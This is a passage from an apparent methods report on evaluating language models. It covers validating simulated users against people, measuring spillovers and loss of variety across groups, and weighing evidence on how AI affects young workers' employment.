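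Jiang and Wang stress that these counts describe their sample, not the whole field. They found both qualifying studies only in a late, targeted search, so they may have missed others. The counts also exclude studies that compare simulations with people only on average success rates, which is a different test.

One proposed experiment tests whether a model can predict how a person will respond to different moves in a negotiation. At one point, an AI assistant is randomly assigned either to make a concession or to repeat its offer with a justification. Beforehand, the model forecasts how likely the person is to accept after each move. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 80% has an error of 0.04 if the person accepts and 0.64 if not. To pass, the forecasts must have lower error than both a version that ignores the move and one that ignores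 the conversation. An evaluator could test a simulated user in the same way by running it 100 times from the same point and using its acceptance rate as the forecast.

### Simulated groups

Evaluators also simulate groups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents that act for different users but share a resource. It compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone. The four settings were a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings.

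The coordinator usually did better. In the computing-budget task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator met one user's special request about twice as often. In the clinic task, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient on time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. But new instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the teams' rate to 95.3%.

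These simulations are useful evidence about the agents, since companies sell the same models for real work. The researchers could also change one feature at a time and test remedies without turning away real patients. The simulations are much weaker evidence about communities, because the users were fictional and language models helped write every scenario. In a real clinic, a patient whose agent failed might call the receptionist. A researcher whose job had been cancelled by a colleague's agent would probably complain, and the laboratory might then agree on rules. The simulations can't show how often people would step in or whether it would help.

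People can also behave differently from a group of agents in the same position. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. A planner who simulated the whole town with agents would have predicted a traffic jam that people might partly avoid.

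### Checking a simulation against people

An evaluator can keep most of the savings by testing widely with simulated users and repeating a small part with people.

1. State the claim and the largest gap between simulated and human results that it could tolerate. Do this before collecting data.
2. Pick easy and hard tasks from every subject in the full evaluation.
3. Recruit people from the population in the claim. Give them and the simulated users the same tasks and tested models, and score both groups in the same way.
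4. Compare the average result for each model.
5. Compare the spread, including message length and success rates by task and by group of users. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients struggled with different scenarios than people did, which an average would hide.
6. Compare the ranking of the models. With three models, guessing gives the right order one time in six, and with five, one time in 120.
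7. Replay real conversations up to a certain point and have the simulator write the next message. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) recommends this alongside full conversations, which can go wrong because of either participant.
8. If the simulator fails, adjust it with one set of human conversations and test it on another.

An evaluator measuring a success rate might tolerate a gap of five points between simulated and human users. Zhou and colleagues' best-case simulators gave a rate 14.2 points too high. Their sample of about 495 human conversations has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the true gap is probably between 10 and 18 points, which is over the five-point limit. Measuring a rate near 64% to within five points takes about 360 human conversations, and measuring it to within ten points takes about 90.

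A claim that model A is better than model B can survive a large gap if the gap is the same for both:

simulated lead = real lead + (gap for A − gap for B)

Suppose model A scores 80% with simulated users and 66% with people, while model B scores 74% and 70%. The simulated score is 14 points too high for A and 4 points too high for B, so A leads by 6 points with simulated users but trails by 4 with people.

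In one of the more encouraging validations, Ivey and colleagues compared their simulations with 15 human studies, in which five AI interviewers questioned 450 people on three topics. Across 12 measures, the simulated and human results correlated at 0.86 on average. A correlation stays high even if every simulated score is too high by the same amount, so this result is better evidence for comparisons between interviewers than for any single score. The researchers also matched the simulated participants' traits to surveys from the human studies, and someone simulating a new population might not have such data.

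Asking experts whether conversations look realistic is a weak substitute for this kind of check. In Ivey and colleagues' study, experts rated the simulated participants higher for realism than the real ones, with averages of 3.51 and 3.34 out of 4.

Simulated users are hardest to validate in dangerous situations, which is also where evaluators most want to use them. It would be wrong to assign teenagers in a crisis to an untested chatbot to find out how well a simulator imitates them. Evaluators can instead replay past conversations that users have agreed to share, or compare the simulator with adults who have milder problems. Both methods leave some doubt about how accurate the simulator is in dangerous cases. A harmful reply to a simulated teenager is still a good reason to fix the model, because it shows that the model can produce such replies. But passing a simulated test doesn't establish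 that real teenagers would be safe.

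## Measuring effects that reach beyond the individual user

A well-run trial can show that a model helps the people who use it without showing that society gains when everyone uses it. Individual effects add up to the social effect only if one person's use doesn't affect other people's outcomes, and often it does. A user may help or harm somebody else, compete for something in fixed supply, such as jobs, or draw on a shared resource, such as the time of scientific reviewers. Some qualities, such as the variety of a set of stories, belong only to groups, so measuring one person can't reveal them.

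### A hundred applicants for ten jobs

Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for ten jobs. Without language models, each has a 10% chance. Then half use a model to write their application letters. Users succeed 15% of the time and the others 5%, so employers hire an average of 7.5 users and 2.5 non-users.

An evaluator who compares users with non-users finds a gain of ten percentage points in the chance of being hired, even if the model was assigned at random. But employers still hire ten people. Each user's chance has risen from 10% to 15%, and each non-user's has fallen from 10% to 5%.

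The comparison favours users however many of them there are. The table assumes that a user always has three times a non-user's chance.

| Share of applicants using the model | User's chance | Non-user's chance | Difference | Number hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | – | 10 |
| 10% | 25% | 8.3% | 16.7 points | 10 |
| 50% | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 10 |
| 90% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 7.1 points | 10 |
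| 100% | 10% | – | – | 10 |

Once everyone uses the model, all the applicants have the same chance as before anyone used it, and the chance of anyone who stops using it falls to about 3%. The trial's result is useful to a single applicant deciding whether to use the model, but a government would be badly mistaken to conclude from it that giving the model to every job seeker would reduce unemployment.

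The example violates what statisticians call *no interference*, the assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people get the treatment. To drop this assumption, let *Y*(*z*, *s*) be the average outcome among users (*z* = 1) or non-users (*z* = 0) when a share *s* of the group uses the model. The evaluator can then ask about three quantities.

| Quantity | Formula | Value when half use the model |
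|---|---|---|
| Difference between users and non-users | *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*) | +10 points |
| Spillover onto non-users | *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0) | −5 points |
| Effect of everyone using it | *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) | 0 (does not depend on *s*) |

An ordinary trial estimates only the difference between users and non-users. Interference, where one person's use affects other people's results, can make that difference smaller than the true effect on users. For example, if pupils with a chatbot explain fractions to classmates without one, the classmates improve too. Suppose users score 60 on a test, their classmates 55, and pupils in a similar school without the chatbot 50. Comparing pupils within the first school shows a gain of five points for users, although they gained ten.

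The number of people hired is one possible outcome, and how well they suit their jobs is another. Employers may choose more suitable people if the model helps applicants describe their skills accurately, but they may choose worse if it makes every letter equally polished, because they may then learn less from the letters. To find out, an evaluator would have to track how well the new staff do their work.

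### Trials that allow for spillovers

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups of people who affect one another, such as classes, firms or towns. An evaluator could offer the letter-writing model to every job seeker in randomly chosen towns and compare total hiring there with total hiring in other towns. The result then includes both gains and losses within a town. The method fails if the effects cross town boundaries, for instance when job seekers commute. Larger regions contain more of the effect, but there are fewer of them to compare.

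People in the same group also tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra person adds less information than an unrelated person would. With *N* people in groups of *m*, the sample is worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people, where *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. A school trial might include 1,000 pupils in 50 classes of 20. If *ρ* is 0.15, randomising whole classes gives about as much precision as randomising 260 unrelated pupils.

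When the units are regions, there can be too few for any statistical test. Three regions can be picked from six in only 20 ways. Even if all three regions with the model did better than all three without it, a result that lopsided, in one direction or the other, would occur by chance one time in ten. With eight regions, four with the model and four without, it would occur one time in 35.

A more informative design also varies the share of users. An evaluator with 60 towns could offer the model to nobody in 20 of them, to a random quarter of job seekers in another 20, and to a random three quarters in the rest. Comparing non-users across the towns shows the spillover, and comparing users shows whether their advantage shrinks as the model spreads. This design leaves fewer towns in each group. Holding the share at a quarter is also hard when anyone can open a free chatbot, so such a trial often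 measures the effect of extra access or training.

The cheapest way to improve an existing trial is to also follow people who don't use the model. Ziems and colleagues call them indirect stakeholders and give the example of a model that helps doctors take clinical notes, which may also affect patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. In the job example, though, following non-users in the same town would show only that 5% of them find work. The evaluator would need to study a town without the model to learn that 10% would otherwise have found work.

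| Design | What it adds | Main cost | Units that usually remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise whole groups | The combined effect on users and non-users in a group | Many people for little precision, and whole institutions have to agree | Dozens of classes or firms, but often fewer than ten regions |
| Vary the share of users between groups | The spillover, and how it changes as use spreads | Several kinds of group to fill, and shares that are hard to enforce | The same groups, split three or more ways |
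| Follow non-users too | Who gains or loses without using the model | Finding these people, getting their consent and keeping in touch | No more than the number of groups they belong to |

### Better stories that resemble each other

Variety can fall even when people don't influence each other. Suppose 100 people write stories alone, each with a different plot, and a model then offers all of them the same slightly better plot. If they all use it, every story may improve, but the number of plots falls from 100 to one.

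Doshi and Hauser tested for a milder form of this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. A random third had no help, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered ideas.

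| Compared with stories written without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as rated by readers | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness, such as suitability for publication | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group (0 to 100) | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The result did not show up in readers' ratings. Each reader saw only six stories, so a plot that was common in the whole collection could still seem novel to them.

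People often quote the rise in similarity as 10.7% for one idea and 8.9% for five. These percentages are the rises divided by 8.1 points, the range of scores among the stories written without AI. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe the scores themselves as rising by 10.7%, but the scores rose by less than one point out of 100. The range is also a poor basis for comparison because one unusual story can widen it. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show whether someone reading the whole collection would notice it.

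How much a loss of variety matters depends on what people want from the collection. Suppose a publisher picks the best of 100 stories whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 1. If their qualities are independent, the best story will be about 2.51 above the average. If a shared idea makes the qualities correlate at 0.5, the best will be about 2.51 × √0.5, or 1.77, above it. Even if the model that caused this correlation also raised the average by 0.3, the publisher's pick would be worse than before, at 2.07 above the old average. A reader who picks one story at random would still benefit from the higher average. Similarity between embeddings doesn't measure this correlation, so the experiment can't show which case applies to real publishing.

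### Whether the loss of variety recurs

Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts for creative work. Each person's ideas were about as varied with either tool, but ideas from different people were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards. A study that measured variety only within each person's work would not have detected this.

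Doshi and Hauser's writers could not discuss their stories with the model, which might have exaggerated how much AI made the stories alike. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and another 400 write sales pitches for a camera. A random half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. The model's own drafts were very similar, and many stories began with "I woke up". People's editing restored much of the variety, but on most embedding measures their final texts were still more alike than those written without AI.

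Jo and Raghavan also promised half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. Among people with the model, the originality bonus led to more varied texts, though the difference was statistically significant only for the sales pitches. These texts were still less varied than the ones people wrote without it. Competition may explain some of the difference between the bonuses, because only the most original submissions won the originality bonus, while everyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus.

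Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study had converged because every idea came from the same prompt, so they had GPT-4o write plots in the style of ten invented personas. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots that GPT-4 wrote from the original prompt. People who received the varied plots then wrote stories that were not significantly more similar to one another than those of people who received none.

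The remedy is plausible, but the failure to replicate is only weak evidence against the original effect. The study had 97 stories, a third as many as Doshi and Hauser's, so its margins of error are about 1.7 times as wide and it could easily have missed an effect of the original size. It also compared the varied plots with no plots, so it can't show that the personas made the difference.

Reviews of the field also report mixed results. PsyPost's *Real world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more* describes a meta-analysis that found a statistically significant increase in similarity between users' work. Another review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), reports more uniform output in some settings and large differences between studies of creativity. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies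 cover only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study outside the laboratory, in which Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, but their openings became more alike across the platform. Chess software isn't a language model, so the study shows only that good advice from a common source can make a population's choices less varied.

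Human raters are a safer choice than model judges for studies that compare writing by people and by models. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), model judges ranked texts inconsistently and favoured those written by models.

### Scientists' output and the range of their topics

The largest study of variety concerns science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature later accepted, analysed 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model classified each paper as using AI or not, based on its title and abstract. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI (0.75%), and its labels agreed well with those experts gave to a sample.

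Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. To measure variety, they placed papers in an embedding space and calculated the diameter of random batches. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was also smaller for AI papers in each of the six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

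Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused these differences, starting with how the study identifies AI users. Its career analysis counts anyone who has published an AI paper. If the comparison of output does the same, prolific scientists are more likely to count as AI users. Suppose every paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, whoever wrote it. A scientist with three papers would have about a 2% chance of being counted, and one with thirty papers about a 20% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI did nothing. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison doesn't fully remove the problem.

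The narrower range of AI papers may also result from how the study selects them. It identifies AI papers by mentions of AI methods in their titles and abstracts, and texts that share vocabulary tend to have similar embeddings. Papers that share any other method, such as X-ray crystallography, might look narrow for the same reason. An evaluator could test this by measuring the range of several groups of papers, each selected by a different shared method.

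Even if AI papers cover fewer topics, science as a whole narrows only if AI draws scientists away from other work, because adding papers to an unchanged literature doesn't remove any topics. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster in areas with plentiful data. This is equally consistent with AI drawing scientists to those areas and with scientists already there adopting AI because it suits their data. Better evidence would come from tracking the range of topics across all papers in a subfield, and comparing subfields that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late.

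The study also reports that papers citing the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often. Hao and colleagues interpret this as crowding around popular topics with little exchange between researchers. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers. Scientists in unrelated fields may be borrowing the same method, in which case they have little reason to cite each other.

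Most of the data predate ChatGPT, and the most common methods were older forms of machine learning. Someone who used a chatbot to draft a paper and didn't mention AI in the abstract would count as a non-user. The study is therefore weak evidence about language models in particular.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) examines 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. The range of ideas contracted after the release of ChatGPT, and reports of no effect became much rarer, though other changes in those years may also have contributed. Evans also worked on the study by Hao and colleagues, so the two findings are not independent. In a separate test, older models produced similar ideas, while newer models that reason before answering produced a wider range. If scientists rely on the newer models, the narrowing could slow.

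*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links the use of AI to greater novelty and more citations. AI papers as a group can still concentrate on fewer topics, even when individual papers combine ideas in ways that are new to their field. This study compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't, so it can't show what AI caused either.

### Hours saved and ideas that wait for a test

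In science, too, a shared resource can limit the benefit of a model. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and its scientists come up with ten. With a model, they come up with 15. Each scientist now generates more ideas, but the laboratory still tests only ten, so its backlog grows by five each month.

A survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK suggests that something like this is happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* in Scientific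 American.

The seven-hour figure is the average among scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If 80% of a group saved seven hours and the rest saved nothing, the average for the whole group would be 5.6. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users. They also estimated their own savings, and METR's first trial showed that experienced programmers can get such estimates badly wrong.

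A growing backlog of ideas can help a laboratory. One that can test ten ideas may do better by choosing them from 15 than by testing the only ten it has, if it can tell which are promising. The survey's evidence on variety is also mixed, since Codreanu and colleagues report both a shift towards safer questions and more insights across disciplines. To learn whether science benefited, an evaluator would have to count confirmed findings, which take years to appear.

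Reviewers' time is another shared resource. Suppose scientists in a field write an average of two papers a year, every paper needs three reviews, and the reviewing is shared equally, so each scientist does six reviews a year. If a model raises the average to three papers, each scientist has to do nine. At five hours per review, that adds 15 hours of work a year. This is little compared with a saving of seven hours a week, but the extra work falls equally on scientists who don't use the model and save no time.

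### Whose gains and losses count

In the job example, the average chance of success is 10% both before and after half the applicants get the model. An evaluator who reports only that average finds no effect, although half the applicants are now half as likely to succeed. If those applicants are mostly people who can't afford a subscription, the model has made hiring less fair without changing the average. Reporting results by group would reveal this, as would reporting how many people ended up worse off and by how much.

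Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for early signs of such inequality in user studies. If a system works worse for some groups there, its effects on society may be unequal too.

Gains can also reduce inequality. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers who scored lowest on a test of creativity gained most. With up to five AI-generated ideas, their stories were 10.7% more novel, while the most creative writers gained little. The data can't show whether the smaller gap is good, since a writing teacher might welcome it and a novelist who earns a living by standing out might not.

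Evaluators also have to decide whether a change is harmful. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower focus could help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner. Variety in answers has no value in itself when parents ask how much medicine to give a feverish child, because all of them should get the same correct dose.

People may define harm differently for the same tool. A hospital that buys a note-taking model may count the minutes doctors save. Doctors may care more about being less tired, and patients about mistakes in their records or who can listen to the recordings. Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for deciding which indirect stakeholders to put first. They suggest considering who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed. The evaluator can ask patients which outcomes matter to them before choosing the measures, and publish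 any disagreement with the results.

Patients deserve particular attention because the hospital chose for them whether to use the model. A doctor who dislikes the model may be able to stop using it, and a participant in a user study can leave, but an applicant who refuses to use a model still competes with others who use one.

Not every such loss is a harm that should stop a product. A company that makes better bread takes customers from other bakers, who didn't agree to it either, and most people accept this because shoppers benefit. In the job example, nobody outside the competition benefits unless employers make better choices. Evaluators can measure whether employers do, and should report non-users' losses separately so that a large gain for users doesn't obscure them.

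## Attributing a social change to language models: the case of jobs

No country can serve as a control group for the effect of language models on employment, so researchers compare occupations, firms or periods. Their findings range from large job losses among some young workers to no measurable effect.

### Exposure scores

Many of these studies start by sorting occupations by *exposure*, meaning how much a language model could speed up the work. The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database, and had people and GPT-4 put every task in one of three categories:

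- Directly exposed: a chatbot could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality.
- Exposed with extra software: a chatbot alone could not do this, but a tool built on one could, for example by searching a company's records.
- Not exposed: neither would save that much time.

A common score, β, gives half weight to tasks that need extra software:

β = share directly exposed + 0.5 × share exposed with extra software

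Suppose an occupation has 20 equally important tasks. If six are directly exposed and eight are exposed with extra software, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

An exposure score of 0.5 is a forecast about tasks, not a prediction that half the jobs will disappear, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses a model for those tasks. Even a measured time saving, such as METR's estimates for programmers, wouldn't show how employment will change. Suppose 100 bookkeepers each handle 20 clients, and a model lets each of them handle 40. If the number of clients stays at 2,000, firms need only 50 bookkeepers. If lower prices raise the number of clients to 5,000, firms need 125. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) notes that many highly exposed occupations are expected to grow.

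Records of actual use give somewhat more direct evidence of the effect on jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index estimates how often people use Claude for each O*NET task, and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it. But it doesn't show how employers respond.

### Difference-in-differences

To get from exposure to an effect, researchers often use a method called *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one:

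effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

*A* is the outcome in the exposed group and *B* is the outcome in the comparison group. Suppose a town has 100 young customer-service workers and 100 young gardeners before chatbots arrive, and 94 customer-service workers and 103 gardeners afterwards. The estimated effect is −6 − 3 = −9 jobs. This estimate assumes that, without chatbots, customer service would have gained 3 jobs, as gardening did.

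This works only if employment in both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. If companies were already moving call centres abroad, customer service might have lost four jobs anyway. AI would then have eliminated only two jobs, and the other seven in the estimate would come from the difference between the groups' trends. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before AI arrived, but nobody can observe whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

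The comparison group also has to be unaffected by AI, but AI's effects can spill over into it. Suppose customer service and gardening each employ 100 young people, and AI leads five of them to become gardeners instead of customer-service workers. Customer service then employs 95 and gardening 105. Subtracting the change in gardening from the change in customer service gives a loss of ten jobs, although all 200 people still have work.

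ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and several other changes around that time could have affected exposed occupations differently from the rest:

- Interest rates: the US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand.
- The end of the pandemic hiring boom: exposed occupations had grown faster than others early in the pandemic, so some employers may have had more office staff than they needed.
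- Tax rules: from 2022, US companies could no longer deduct research and software-development costs immediately, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers.
- Outsourcing and remote work: a company whose staff work remotely may find it easier to hire abroad and harder to train beginners.
- Disrupted schooling: recent graduates may have learned less during the pandemic.

### Young workers in US payroll records

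*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, a difference of 21 percentage points. Employment in the more exposed group was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

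Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell behind because firms hired fewer of them; they didn't leave their jobs at a higher rate. Earlier versions of the study led with regression estimates of 13% and 16%, so comparing those with the new 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. Measured the same way as the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive rather than causal, but they tested several other explanations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using a set of firms whose records go back to 2018.

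| Adjustment for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 10 |
| All three | −8.0 | 11 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate and leaves it compatible with zero. It is hard to say whether researchers should adjust for it. The adjustment removes a bias if graduates lost out because of disrupted schooling, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The data can't separate these two explanations well, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

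The interest-rate check may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly through industries that produce goods. However, the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Tax rules probably do not explain the whole gap, because leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference.

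The end of the pandemic boom explains only part of the longer decline. Employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It then fell by about 30 points, returning to its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and dropping another 17 points after that. If the fall had only reversed the boom, it should have stopped at the 2018–19 level. But the two groups had not moved in parallel before ChatGPT, so there is little reason to assume that they would have done so afterwards without it.

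The most specific evidence that AI is the cause comes from the usage data. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks for them, and the link was weaker for older workers. It didn't fall in the same way in occupations where Claude mostly assisted people. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Outsourcing might, because a task that someone can hand to a chatbot may also be easy to hand to a contractor.

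The 19% figure may also not apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where the interval includes zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. They differed most for education, health and public administration, partly because the bureau had changed how it weights the survey. Jobs may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample, which contains few small businesses.

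### Chatbot users in Denmark

Exposure scores don't show who used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including accountants, journalists and software developers. In their 2024 survey, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then used difference-in-differences to compare people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't.

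The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. One reason may be that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, so they could save time without recording fewer hours.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as in the US. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut early-career jobs more than other workplaces.

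The second comparison is between workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots and workplaces where they did not, but workers used chatbots in both. About 40% of workers had used them at work where the employer did nothing to promote them, and active support from employers raised that share to nearly 80%. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of users, this comparison captures only about two fifths of the effect of going from no users to everyone. Employers also chose whether to encourage chatbots, and those that did may have been growing faster for other reasons.

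### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University, working with the Brookings Institution, asked whether the mix of occupations in the US has changed unusually fast. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains. Researchers can measure such changes with a dissimilarity index:

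*D* = ½ Σ |share of workers in occupation *i* now − share at the start|

If two occupations employ 60% and 40% of workers at first and 55% and 45% later, *D* is 5%, meaning that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

The Yale Budget Lab compared the change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release with the changes that followed the spread of computers and the internet. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was in wide use. The lab also found no increase in the AI exposure of unemployed people's previous occupations, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived*. In a June 2026 update, the lab again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's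 *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

### Where the studies conflict

| Study | Data | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% shortfall in the more exposed occupations |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys linked to official records | Chatbot adopters and non-adopters in exposed occupations | Up to December 2024 | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
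| Yale Budget Lab | US household survey | The occupational mix now and in earlier waves of technology | From November 2022, updated in June 2026 | No sign of unusual disruption due to AI |

The Yale and payroll results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers comes to about 1% of all employees, which an index covering every age could easily miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job loss. Total employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

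The payroll and Danish studies agree that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but they point to different causes. If AI is responsible, the decline should be largest in firms that use it, and in Denmark it wasn't. There are several possible reasons:

- The Danish records end 18 months earlier, before companies had access to the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.
- Firms without AI may also hire fewer beginners, because they expect to need fewer soon or are losing business to competitors with AI.
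- Something other than AI may have caused the decline in both countries.

The choice of outcome affects what studies of new graduates find. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that for new graduates in the most exposed subjects, employment initially fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

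Both results can be true. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop still counts as employed. And if a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which is hard to detect in a general survey.

The findings on remote work conflict more directly. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained. Lambert and Schindler had used job advertisements and online professional profiles, so the results probably differ because of the data. Neither study's data covers the whole workforce.

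### A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. Extending the trend from 2005 to 2019 gives about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report lists AI as a possible cause, and higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible contributors.

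A gap between the actual number and the trend shows that growth has slowed, but not why. Its size depends on the years used for the trend and on the assumption that the old growth rate would have continued. If the prediction instead assumed growth about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower for the seven years since 2019, there would be no gap. An ageing workforce could explain some of that slowdown. The period from 2005 to 2019 also includes a deep recession, and a trend that started after it would probably be steeper and give a larger gap.

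The timing is another reason for caution. The report's count of about 700,000 lost white-collar jobs starts in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Comparing the two groups accounts for changes that affected all workers equally, but higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may have affected office work more.

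The report's figures on job advertisements are more closely tied to AI. In industries where AI is widely used, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share barely changed across the whole economy. That average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so it may be an unusually high baseline.

### AI's effect on output

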